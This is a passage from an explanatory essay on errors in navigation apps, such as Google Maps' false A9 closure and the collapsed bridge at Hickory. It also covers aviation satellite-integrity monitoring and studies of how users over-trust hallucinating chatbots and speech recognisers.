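| Several people had told Google about the collapse | Lawsuit |
| A Hickory resident reported it in September 2020, and Google replied in November that it was reviewing her report | Emails filed with the lawsuit |
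| Google took no further action | Lawsuit |

The emails are the strongest evidence that Google had been warned, because the company can check them against its own records. They include the resident's report, sent through the "suggest an edit" feature, that Google Maps was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. If the emails are genuine, Google received the correct information two years before Paxson died. They don't show whether an employee read her report or what evidence the company required before removing a road.

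Schoenbaum (2023) reported in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* that Google did not immediately comment when the family sued. Its spokesperson José Castañeda later expressed sympathy for the family and said that the company aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. He did not say whether Google had known about the bridge.

The legal question is whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it by failing to redirect or warn him. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching note for law courses, treats the earlier reports as the key evidence. It says that Google obviously had no duty to repair the bridge but arguably had one to warn drivers or reroute them. The suit was still pending in the 2023 accounts, and it is unclear whether a court has since decided it or the parties have settled.

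If a resident had told Google which bridge was missing, the company has a much weaker argument that it couldn't have known. Without such a report, Google could say, like the developer of the chatbot that invented a university campus, that it can't know everything, including the state of a private bridge.

### The weekend the A9 looked closed

On Friday 18 September 2026, Google Maps began showing the A9 as closed between Dunkeld and Pitlochry, in Perthshire. It sent drivers onto the U163, a winding single-track road with no passing places that runs through the villages of Guay and Tulliemet. Clubic, a French technology site relaying the BBC's reporting, describes motorhomes, a large coach, cars with trailers and someone transporting a boat on the road.

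Traffic ran in both directions, so when two vehicles met, drivers had to reverse to let each other through. Some pulled into fields, according to *Navigacija jih je zavedla*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. Joanne Boyne, who lives in Guay, took 45 minutes to reach her parents' house, a trip that normally takes ten. Her parents had not left home since Friday, even for a walk, because the road was too dangerous. Residents also feared that ambulances and fire engines would not get through.

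In the toy network the detour always takes 9 minutes, but a real detour slows down when everyone takes it. Google's live data should have shown the delays on the U163. However, if a closure removes the main road from the network, the program can't choose that road, however slow the detour gets. If the program had treated the closure as merely likely, it could at some point have sent drivers back to the A9.

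The day after the diversions began, Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, wrote on X that the A9 was open and warned drivers that the alternative route was unsuitable. The false closure still stayed on Google Maps until Monday. At about 7:50 that morning, Boyne saw three cars on the A9 waiting to turn onto the U163, more than she had ever seen there at that hour.

A Google spokesperson said a technical problem had temporarily displayed inaccurate closures and the company had removed them, but did not explain the cause. Laura Hansler of A9 Dual Action, a group that campaigns for a dual carriageway, said the correction came after a member of the group contacted the Google Maps team in London. According to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026), users were still reporting traffic problems days later.

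Google Maps had already caused a similar problem further south on the A9. During roadworks between Perth and Luncarty, it showed the road as closed when it was open, and sent traffic through villages such as Almondbank. A local councillor, Claire McLaren, told The Courier that the council and residents had contacted Google many times. Each time, the map showed the road as open again, then changed back to closed within a couple of days. One possible explanation is that Google corrected its map while one of its data sources still listed the closure, so the next update restored the error. Google told the newspaper it had fixed the problem but did not say what had caused it.

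Several other false closures involved roads with real but smaller restrictions. 9colonne, an Italian news agency, reports that Google Maps told drivers to leave the Brenner motorway between Bolzano and Trento when maintenance had only narrowed the carriageway. In *Restricting Unauthorized Closures of Major Highways in Alaska*, a post on the forum of Google's navigation app Waze, a user complains that editors marked highways as fully closed when wildfires had mostly caused delays. Detours there can take more than eight hours. In *Road closure information*, Waze tells road authorities to report a closure only if all lanes are closed.

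A route close to the A9 really was closed in September 2026. Traffic Scotland's *A9 Closure of General Wade's Road Between Tay Crossing to Ballinluig* announces that part of an old military road and cycle route near Guay will be shut until June 2027. The notice is at most an example of how confusion could arise, since a program or a hurried editor could misread its title as a closure of the A9 itself. Nothing links it to Google's error, and the path had already been closed for seven months when that error began.

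### German motorways and old crash reports around Chicago

A much larger false alarm occurred in Germany on 29 May 2025, the Ascension Day holiday. Google Maps showed red dots for closures on motorways around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other cities, and many drivers took long detours. CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* reports that police in several affected areas could not confirm the closures. Parts of the Netherlands and Belgium also seemed to be affected. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany* (2025) reports that only genuine closures remained on the map by the afternoon.

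Google said its information came from third-party providers, public sources and users, but did not name the source of the error. Earlier that month the app had falsely shown motorway tunnels in the state of Thuringia as closed. Google corrected this after the police complained.

The German error should have been easier to detect automatically than the one in Scotland, because a single road can close at any time, but dozens of motorways across a country would hardly ever close on the same morning. A check on the number of new closures could have kept them off the map until someone had contacted the police. A Facebook user quoted in the German press similarly doubted that the authorities could have closed every motorway without the traffic news mentioning it.

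The traffic news was a good independent check, because German stations don't depend on Google for news of closures. Another app may be less independent. Government Technology's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns were closed?* recommends comparing several apps, which could well have helped that day. But Google owns Waze, and, according to the Alaska post, other navigation apps use Waze's data. Different companies can also make the same mistake. *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council* (Hogg, 2024) reports that the council wrote to both companies because their maps kept sending vehicles down a flight of steps.

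In October 2026, users around Chicago noticed that reports of crashes and other incidents stayed on Google Maps for hours or even days. Normally, the app asks other drivers whether the hazard is still there, and a report expires if nobody confirms it. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, also saw many reports around Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City. The cause was unknown when he wrote the article.

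Automatic expiry works for a crash, which a tow truck will probably clear within hours, but it would be dangerous for a collapsed bridge, whose closure has to stay on the map even if nobody confirms it for years. A navigation service therefore needs to record the type of each obstruction as well as its location.

### What evidence could have corrected the errors

Phone movements, user reports and data from road authorities could have exposed each error, but their usefulness differed greatly between the two cases.

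| Evidence | Bridge in Hickory | A9 in Perthshire |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | None could cross, but few would have crossed an intact bridge on a quiet road | Phones still crossed the "closed" stretch if their owners ignored the diversion |
| Users | At least one report in 2020, according to the lawsuit | A campaign group contacted Google's London team |
| Authorities | No state or local authority maintained the bridge | Transport Scotland knew the road was open but sends Google no data |

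On a quiet road, an absence of phones suggests a closure only if it lasts a long time. Suppose that, when the bridge was intact, an average of one person a week crossed it with a phone that sent its location to Google. If the crossings were independent, the chance of a week without any would be about 37%, so an empty week would be no reason for suspicion. The chance of a year without any would be less than 1 in 10²². By 2022 the bridge at Hickory had been impassable for nine years, so Google could have suspected a closure from phone data even if hardly anyone had used the bridge before.

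This evidence has limits too, since a road can be empty because it leads to a single house or because residents have moved away. Drivers turning back are a more specific sign. If the app sends people towards a bridge and they repeatedly stop and turn back at the same place, something is probably wrong there. The resident's report that Google was directing people over the bridge suggests that some drivers had turned back in Hickory. Google's published descriptions of its routing cover traffic speeds and incidents but don't mention looking for drivers who turn back.

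Phone data can also mislead. deCourville recalls that a German artist used 99 phones to create a fake traffic jam on Google Maps in 2020. User reports can be faked too, so Waze limits how often people can make them. According to Waze's *Report road closures*, when a driver reports a closure, Waze immediately changes that driver's route but shows the closure on the map only after more users report it.

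Waiting for a second report makes sense on a busy road, where another driver will soon pass, but on a quiet road it could take months. Judging by the toy network, a navigation service should act on weaker evidence there. Even if only one in ten reports of a collapsed bridge is true, a single report raises the expected time for the bridge route to 4 + 0.1 × 120, or 16 minutes, well above the 9 minutes for the alternative. Diverting drivers while someone investigates would therefore be better for them.

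Applying the same rule to a road like the A9 would cause much more disruption, because nine out of ten closures would be false and each false one would push thousands of vehicles through villages. Drivers' travel times don't include the time villagers would lose or the danger they would face. But a busy road also provides better evidence, so the service can require more of it before marking the road closed. A low threshold for quiet roads and a higher one for busy roads would have given the right result in both Hickory and Perthshire.

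Official data might also have helped in Scotland. Transport Scotland told Hansler that it had no direct relationship with companies such as Google and sent them no data. *Make your geospatial data accessible and useful to everyone* describes a free way for public bodies to supply their data to Google. But a list of closures would have corrected the false closure only if Google had assumed that any road missing from the list was open. There was probably no official feed for the bridge in Hickory, because neither the state nor the town looked after the bridge.

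Several corrections came after someone with authority or a direct contact complained, as police did in Thuringia. In Utah, Google Maps repeatedly sent people who had searched for "Utah" up a remote dirt road, where an 18-wheel truck got stuck in the mud. Google fixed the error after nine incidents and pressure from the sheriff's office, according to OECD's *Google Maps glitch strands drivers on Utah's East Mountain* (2024), another AI-generated summary. The resident in Hickory used Google's public form, which led to no correction if the lawsuit is right.

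### How a diversion removes the evidence

Waze publishes a rule for detecting false closures. If many vehicles enter a closed stretch within a short time, Waze suspends the closure, and it restores the closure if traffic then almost stops. Wazeopedia, the guide for Waze's map editors, says that a closure placed on an open road by mistake should therefore affect drivers for only a few minutes. Google Maps may use a different rule.

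The rule can fail because drivers who follow the diversion don't use the closed road, so they can't show that it is open. Suppose 100 users of an app approach an open road every ten minutes, and the app suspends a closure if at least 20 of them enter the road. If the app wrongly shows the road as closed and 70 users follow the diversion, the other 30 drive on and the closure disappears after ten minutes. If 85 follow the diversion, only 15 drive on and the closure stays. The error lasts longest when drivers trust the app most, because they leave the road as empty as a real closure would.

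Once enough drivers obey a false closure, the app can't tell from the number of phones on the road whether it is really closed. The closure diverts traffic, and the lack of traffic makes it look correct. Comparing two Whisper transcripts similarly misses invented text that appears in both, but a false closure also prevents the evidence against it from appearing.

This probably doesn't fully explain the A9. Three cars waiting to turn off were unusual for that junction, but they can't have been the only traffic on a trunk road on a Monday morning. Drivers who knew the area or didn't use Google Maps had no reason to leave the A9, and some of their phones were presumably still sending their locations. Google must therefore have lacked a check like the one in Waze, set its threshold too high, or had a fault that overrode the evidence. Google didn't specify which in its brief statement.

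Editors can also switch off Waze's check. This is useful where two roads run side by side, because the app may place a phone on the wrong one. Traffic on an open road could then reopen the closed road next to it, as Waze's *Mastering the "Turn Off Traffic Detection" in the WME* explains. But according to Waze's *Inform drivers of large-scale unplanned disruptions*, the app then ignores all live traffic and stops monitoring the closure for changes. An editor who selects this option for the wrong road therefore creates a false closure that traffic cannot correct.

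A navigation service could check a listed closure by sending a few drivers down the road. On the A9 this would have exposed the error quickly without harming them, but at Snow Creek it could have killed someone. It is safer to ask drivers who are already on the road, as Google does for crashes, or to call the road authority. Neither would have been difficult on the A9, where Transport Scotland had publicly announced that the road was open.

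### Drivers, road owners and the scale of the service

Google can fairly argue that drivers must still watch the road when they use a map. After a real closure in Coldstream, British Columbia, Google Maps sent people across muddy fields and private lawns. The authorities stressed that drivers are legally responsible for their actions, according to Supercar Blondie's *Canadian authorities warn drivers to be careful using Google Maps*. That position is reasonable when drivers can see the field in front of them, whatever their reasons for following the app.

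It is less convincing for Paxson, who was driving in the dark towards an edge with no barrier or sign. A family following Google Maps to a wedding in Uttar Pradesh, India, went into a canal in darkness and heavy rain, and five people were hurt, according to OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal*. A driver's natural independent check on a route is to look at the road, but visibility is worst at night and in rain, when people on unfamiliar roads depend most on the app.

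Watching the road doesn't help much with a false closure either. The A9 looks open at the turn-off for the U163 whether or not a crash has blocked it ten kilometres further on. A driver would have needed another source, such as Transport Scotland's post, to know that the diversion was wrong.

The people responsible for the bridge could have prevented Paxson's death much more directly by putting up a barrier, which would have protected all drivers, whether or not they used Google Maps. Leaving the bridge without one for years was a serious failure, whatever Google knew. But responsibility for the private road was unclear after the developer's company dissolved, and the family is suing the property managers partly to establish who was responsible. If a road has no functioning owner, a correct map matters more, because nobody else is likely to warn drivers.

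The strongest point in Google's favour is its scale. People drove more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps in 2020, according to Lau. *Neu in Google Maps*, a post on Google's German blog, reports more than two billion monthly users and over 100 million map updates a day. If one update in a million were wrong, the map would still gain 100 errors a day. Most trips evidently end without trouble, and the app also steers people around real closures and traffic jams, though these successes don't make the news.

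These figures don't provide an error rate, because nobody outside Google knows how many closures are missing or false. News reports cover a death or a blocked village, but rarely someone who takes a five-minute detour around a road and never learns it was open. Even a very low error rate would show little about how Google handles reported errors.

Google's responsibility is clearest when it comes to correcting its own map. It could have removed the bridge in Hickory from its routes after the first credible report, though it could not have repaired the bridge or put up a barrier. In Scotland, the road authority had kept the A9 open and told the public so, but only Google could remove the false closure from its map.

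## Aircraft satellite navigation, which must report when it cannot be trusted

Nothing on the drivers' phones indicated that the A9 was really open. Airliners use the same GPS satellites as phones, but an aircraft's receiver is formally required to warn the crew when its position may be too far wrong for what they are doing.

EGNOS is the European system that checks and corrects GPS signals for aircraft. The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the European Union's space agency, EUSPA, defines the aviation term "integrity" as a measure of the trust users can place in a system's information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they must not use it.

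Four quantities make this definition precise. The alert limit is the largest position error that the rules allow without a warning. The protection level is an upper bound on the current error, which the receiver calculates without measuring the error itself. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding the alert limit and the warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the crew gets no warning within that time.

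EUSPA's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) gives the requirements that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets for each type of flight. These are the figures for a Category I precision approach, in which pilots can descend on instruments to about 60 metres above the ground before they have to see the runway:

| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
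| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 10–35 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Risk of losing the service | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

At most one approach in five million may involve a dangerous error without a timely warning. The limits are much looser where aircraft have more room. Over an ocean, the horizontal alert limit is 7.4 kilometres and the time to alert is five minutes.

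The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit. With a vertical limit of 35 metres, there are four possible results:

| Actual error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 m | The crew can use the position |
| 3 m | 45 m | Warning, although the position is good |
| 38 m | 45 m | Warning, and the position is bad |
| 38 m | 20 m | Silent error |

In the second row, the receiver abstains because it can't show that the position is good enough.

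### How extra satellites expose an error

A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the aircraft somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. The distance to a second satellite narrows this to a circle, and the distance to a third leaves two points, one of them usually far out in space.

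Three distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. But a clock error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by about 300 metres:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error + other errors

The receiver needs a fourth satellite to calculate the clock error along with the three coordinates. With four measurements and four unknowns, it can almost always find a position that fits exactly, even if one measurement is badly wrong.

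Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, uses extra satellites to check the calculated position. NBAA's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, a page from a US business aviation association, explains that the receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a faulty one and six to exclude it. With five satellites, the receiver detects a fault when the fifth distance doesn't fit the position calculated from the other four. It can't tell which satellite is faulty, because any four of the distances fit some position. With six, the receiver can leave one out and still compare five, which will agree only if the one left out is the faulty one.

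A simpler example has one unknown, the position of a vehicle on a straight track. The vehicle is at the 1,000-metre mark, and beacons measure its position with a normal error of up to 5 metres. Beacon A gives 1,002 metres. If beacon A were wrong, there would be no way to detect the error with only this reading, just as with four satellites.

Beacon C has a fault and gives 1,060 metres, which is 58 more than beacon A's reading of 1,002. Normal errors could explain a difference of at most 10 metres, so the vehicle's computer can warn the driver, but it can't tell which beacon is wrong. Then beacon B gives 998. That is only 4 metres from A's reading but far from C's, so the computer excludes C and averages the other two to get 1,000.

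The example also shows how to calculate a protection level. Suppose C has a small fault and gives 1,008. No two readings differ by more than 10 metres, so there is no alarm, and the average of the three is about 1,002.7. The fault goes unnoticed, but the position is wrong by less than 3 metres.

In the worst case, A and B both give 1,005 and C gives 1,015. The average is then 1,008.3, so a single fault that passes the test can't make the position wrong by more than about 8.3 metres, which is the protection level. With only A and C, the protection level would be 10 metres. If the alert limit were 9 metres, the driver could rely on three beacons but not on two, even if all the readings were perfect.

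Real measurement errors have no firm maximum, so aircraft receivers work with probabilities. This requires knowing how large normal errors are and how often faults occur. According to an expert report from around 2010, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, GPS has historically had about three signal faults a year across all satellites, or roughly one per satellite every 100,000 hours.

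### Monitoring from the ground

RAIM is useful because the satellites' operators can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad signal. But according to the FAA report, the basic version only has to catch horizontal errors of around 200 metres, which is not precise enough for a descent to 60 metres.

EGNOS adds a check from the ground, using 38 monitoring stations at precisely known locations to measure errors in the GPS signals. Every second, the stations send their measurements to two control centres, which calculate corrections and estimate the remaining error. EGNOS broadcasts these results through satellites above the equator, and the aircraft's receiver uses them to calculate its protection levels. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* confirms that EGNOS meets the six-second requirement.

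The *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), published by the system's operator, ESSP, lists no case in which the error at a monitoring station reached the protection level without a warning. For the less demanding approaches that use only horizontal guidance, the error came closest at Djerba in Tunisia, where it once reached 89% of the protection level. In Toulouse it never exceeded 25%.

This is a good record, but it can't prove that the risk is as low as the rules require. The 32 stations the report lists for these approaches together provide about 280,000 hours of observation a year. The permitted risk is one in ten million per hour. Even if silent errors were ten times as frequent as that, the stations would have about a 75% chance of recording none in a year. Engineers therefore also have to analyse how the system could fail and show that its monitors would catch each failure.

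### What the crew sees and does

Before a flight, crews can check whether enough satellites will be in view. Flying's *Revisiting RAIM* says that pilots without WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS, must do this. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* adds that the receiver can determine whether there will be enough at the destination.

During the flight, pilots can get two warnings. One means that the receiver has too few satellites to run the check. *RAIM Prediction*, a page on the training site The Wise Pilot, notes that the position may still be acceptable, but the receiver can't confirm this. The other means that the check has found that the measurements contradict each other. Whisper and most chatbots give users neither warning.

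The crew can act on the warning without working out how large the error is. If it comes before the final descent, they don't begin the descent, and if it comes later, they break off the approach and climb away. They can then try again with another aid, such as the radio beams of an instrument landing system, or fly to a different airport.

### What the assurance costs

EGNOS needs monitoring stations, two control centres staffed around the clock, and a spare transmitting station for each of its satellites. Manufacturers normally show that a receiver's design, testing and production meet an official standard, and installing the receiver in an aircraft needs separate approval.

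Airlines also have to deal with false alarms, which are warnings given when the position is good. The FAA report assumes a limit of 4 false alarms per million 15-second intervals for approaches down to 60 metres. If an approach takes two and a half minutes, that allows about one false alarm in 25,000 approaches. ICAO's limit for errors without a timely warning is one in five million approaches, so the designers accept false alarms about 200 times as often as missed warnings.

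False alarms can be dangerous too. If EGNOS wrongly marked every GPS satellite as unusable, some receivers could lose ordinary GPS and RAIM as well, possibly while the crew was climbing away from an abandoned approach. EUSPA treats such an error as a critical safety event if it lasts more than a minute.

EGNOS meets ICAO's integrity requirement but not its continuity requirement, which limits how often the service may drop out during an operation. In the core of EGNOS's service area, EUSPA promises that the risk of an interruption is below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, which could be more than 12 times ICAO's limit. ICAO still lets national authorities publish approaches if they prepare for the extra interruptions. This compromise is reasonable because a crew can climb away if it loses guidance, but may not know it needs to if the guidance is false.

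On 13 October 2025, EGNOS lost its signals completely. The open service for ordinary users returned later that day, but the aviation service did not fully return until 17 October. Four days is more than 1% of a year, so approaches down to 60 metres missed their target of 99% availability everywhere in the service area. Without the outage, more than 99% of the area would have met the target.

Solar activity caused a longer restriction in the north. It disturbs the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere that delays satellite signals. From November 2024 to February 2025, ESSP suspended these approaches north of 60° latitude, an area that includes nearly all of Finland. It then restored them gradually and reached full coverage again on 3 July.

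### Errors that pass the test

RAIM tests whether the measurements agree, so it can miss errors that affect all of them in the same way. If all three beacons on the track gave readings 60 metres too high, they would still agree. If only B and C did, the computer would exclude A, the one correct beacon.

The FAA report gives a more realistic example. Operators need to know the Earth's exact orientation in space to convert satellite orbits into positions on the ground. If they used the same wrong value for every satellite, the distances would still be consistent with one another, but the approach path would no longer lead to the runway. Comparing GPS with Europe's Galileo satellites could expose this error if the two systems determine the Earth's orientation independently.

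The test also covers only the position. If an aircraft's database contained a wrong approach path, the receiver would guide the crew along it with a valid protection level. The FAA report leaves such errors to other safeguards. Google Maps could likewise have had the exact position of Philip Paxson's Jeep while directing him over a collapsed bridge.

Satellite signals can also be faked deliberately, and airline crews have reported this near several conflict zones in recent years. RAIM may detect the false signals if they are inconsistent with each other or with the real ones. But if they all match the same wrong position, the receiver can pass its own test and show the crew that position without a warning.

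EGNOS can't reliably fill this gap, because its stations check the signals at their own locations, and a false signal that reaches an aircraft may never reach a station. ESSP's clean record for 2025 is therefore not evidence that airliners received no false signals that year. EUSPA's 2023 document lists deliberate interference, including false signals, among the causes of abnormal performance, but says that in all these cases "the integrity is always guaranteed". That claim seems too strong, at least for false signals that agree with each other.

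The best protection is a source of position that doesn't use satellites. The FAA report recommends keeping one, although ground beacons are expensive to maintain. Aircraft can also track their own movement with onboard sensors, which don't depend on radio signals but have errors that grow over time.

### What speech recognisers and chatbots lack

Speech recognition meets some of the method's requirements. The recording is fixed and usually has one correct transcript, so a program can compare the transcripts that several recognisers produce from the same audio. If a sentence about a mixing bowl appears in only one of them, it is probably a hallucination.

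Speech recognition lacks a known error model like the one for satellite navigation. Engineers can estimate how often satellites fail and how large their normal errors are, but nobody has comparable figures for how often two speech recognisers invent the same sentence. Recognisers trained on the same online videos could easily invent the same stock phrases. Word errors also have no natural scale like metres, as the mix-up of "Anna" and "Hannah" shows.

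A chatbot's answer about a birthday can also be compared with other answers, since only one date is right. But ten answers from the same model can share an error, just as ten measurements from one satellite can.

Open-ended text has no single quantity to measure. Two accurate biographies of the same person may share almost no sentences, because one covers her research and the other her political career. A program can compare claims where they overlap, but it can't treat every difference as a sign of error. Without a common quantity and an error model, it can't calculate a protection level for the whole text.

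Developers can still set different limits for different uses, as aviation does for flying over oceans and approaching runways. The proposal to tell a language model how confident it must be before answering is similar. Developers could also adopt aviation's distinction between a failed check and a missing one. A shop's chatbot could tell customers that a document contradicts its answer, or that it found no document to check the answer against. The second message wouldn't mean the answer was wrong, but it would give customers a reason to ask an employee before buying.

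## Whether users catch the errors, and what checking costs

People who use chatbots, speech recognisers and navigation apps mostly have to find the errors themselves, and many don't look for them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees trusted the output of language models without checking it. More than half said that relying on it too much had led to mistakes at work.

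These are people's accounts of their own habits. Researchers have tested whether people can catch errors when they try by showing them right and wrong answers and asking which ones they believe.

### Judging an answer by its wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which participants didn't see.

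In the first part, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives AUROC scores, which measure how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
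| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were useful for identifying likely errors, but readers received very little of that information. People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers.

The other 179 participants read explanations worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also responded to the stated level of certainty. When the researchers counted only the cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, readers' estimates were more accurate.

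However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know the correct ones. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning therefore helps most when the user can look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

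The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time. Today's chatbots may be easier or harder for readers to judge, but the experiment shows that people reading a fluent explanation can miss uncertainty that is visible in the model's own numbers.

### What "I'm not sure, but" changes

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of its eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or the more impersonal "It's not clear, but".

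| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. The first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, since the group that saw them also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge. Hedges that reflect real uncertainty should help more.

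The people without AI answers did best, but this result depends on the system being wrong half the time. On questions the AI got right, 88.5% of people who saw its unhedged answers were right, compared with 77.9% of those without AI. On questions it got wrong, 33.0% of people who saw its unhedged answers were right, compared with 64.7% of those without AI. If these percentages held for a more accurate system, its answers would help users overall if it were right more than about 75% of the time. They might not hold, because people would probably trust a more accurate system more and catch fewer of its errors.

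An answer's wording greatly affects whether people rely on it. In a trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's".

Showing uncertainty with numbers and colours has been less successful than expressing it in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions and showed some of them a language model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Participants opened the linked sources for 32% of questions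 when they saw scores for each step, compared with 56% without scores.

This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because a hedge prompts people to be careful, whereas a detailed display can give the impression that the system has already done the checking. Language models also often report high confidence in wrong answers, and an accurate display of that confidence will wrongly reassure users.

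### Automation bias

Researchers studying aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a doctor might treat an illness that an AI scribe hallucinated (commission) or overlook an allergy that the scribe left out (omission).

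*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms they rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
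| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the best available evidence of the correct answer on the screen in front of them. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group followed or was swayed by many of the wrong suggestions. The lawyers who filed invented cases would have had to open another database to find the error.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a program's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which implies that they overruled most of the errors. Still, 10% of the errors led to unnecessary drugs.

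Users will probably become less vigilant as a system improves, because each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. If one output in ten is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a careful user finds an error about every 20 minutes of checking. If one in a thousand is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. The mammogram experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because all the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions first. A proper test would compare them with a group that saw errors from the start.

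If users' vigilance falls far enough, improving a system can increase the number of errors they miss. For example, if a system makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs and its users catch 90% of them, they miss 100. If a new version makes only 200 errors in the same number of outputs, but its users have relaxed and catch 40%, they miss 120.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is difficult to verify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

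### Serious incidents with satellite navigation

Drivers can check a navigation device's directions against the road ahead, but some still follow them into danger. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues collected serious incidents in which a navigation device or app played a part. They asked police departments and national agencies in the United States and Germany for data but found no official record of such incidents, so they used news reports.

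They searched a news database for English-language articles published since 2010 and found 408 relevant ones. After removing opinion columns and duplicate reports, they had 158 separate incidents:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash involving a single vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
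| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespassing | 5 |

In total, 52 people died. The researchers identified a technical cause in 120 incidents, and in 64 of these the map had missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface, width or the height of a bridge over it. Only three involved a temporary blockage. The typical problem was therefore a real, open road that was unsuitable for the vehicle. A lorry driver may not notice that a road is unsuitable until a low bridge comes into view.

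In the reports that showed whether the driver was local, 78% of drivers were not. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." Visitors have less local knowledge to help them question a route, but they also use navigation more, so the 78% doesn't show how much worse they are at catching errors.

Like the reports about Google Maps, these articles can't show how often incidents happen, because they give neither the total number of incidents nor the number of trips. The share of fatal incidents in the collection is probably too high, since journalists favour serious cases. Journalists also have more reason to mention a navigation device when a lorry hits a low bridge than when two cars collide at a junction. This may partly explain why single-vehicle crashes made up 57% of crashes in the collection but only 15% in US crash statistics.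 The study doesn't compare drivers who use navigation with drivers who use paper maps, who also get lost and look away from the road.

### The cost of checking 10,000 outputs

Suppose a company produces 10,000 outputs and 1.4% of them are wrong, which is the error rate from the study of Whisper's invented sentences. Without any warnings, the company has to check all 10,000 outputs or accept 140 errors.

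Now the company adds a detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs:

- errors flagged: 0.8 × 140 = 112
- correct outputs flagged: 0.05 × 9,860 = 493
- outputs to check: 112 + 493 = 605
- errors missed: 140 − 112 = 28

At two minutes per check, checking time falls from 333 hours to about 20. But this assumes the checker recognises every error. If the checker overlooks a third of the 112 flagged errors, about 37 remain, along with the 28 the detector missed.

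| Procedure | Outputs to check | Errors left, perfect checker | Errors left, checker overlooks a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | 0 | 47 |
| Check flagged outputs | 605 | 28 | 65 |

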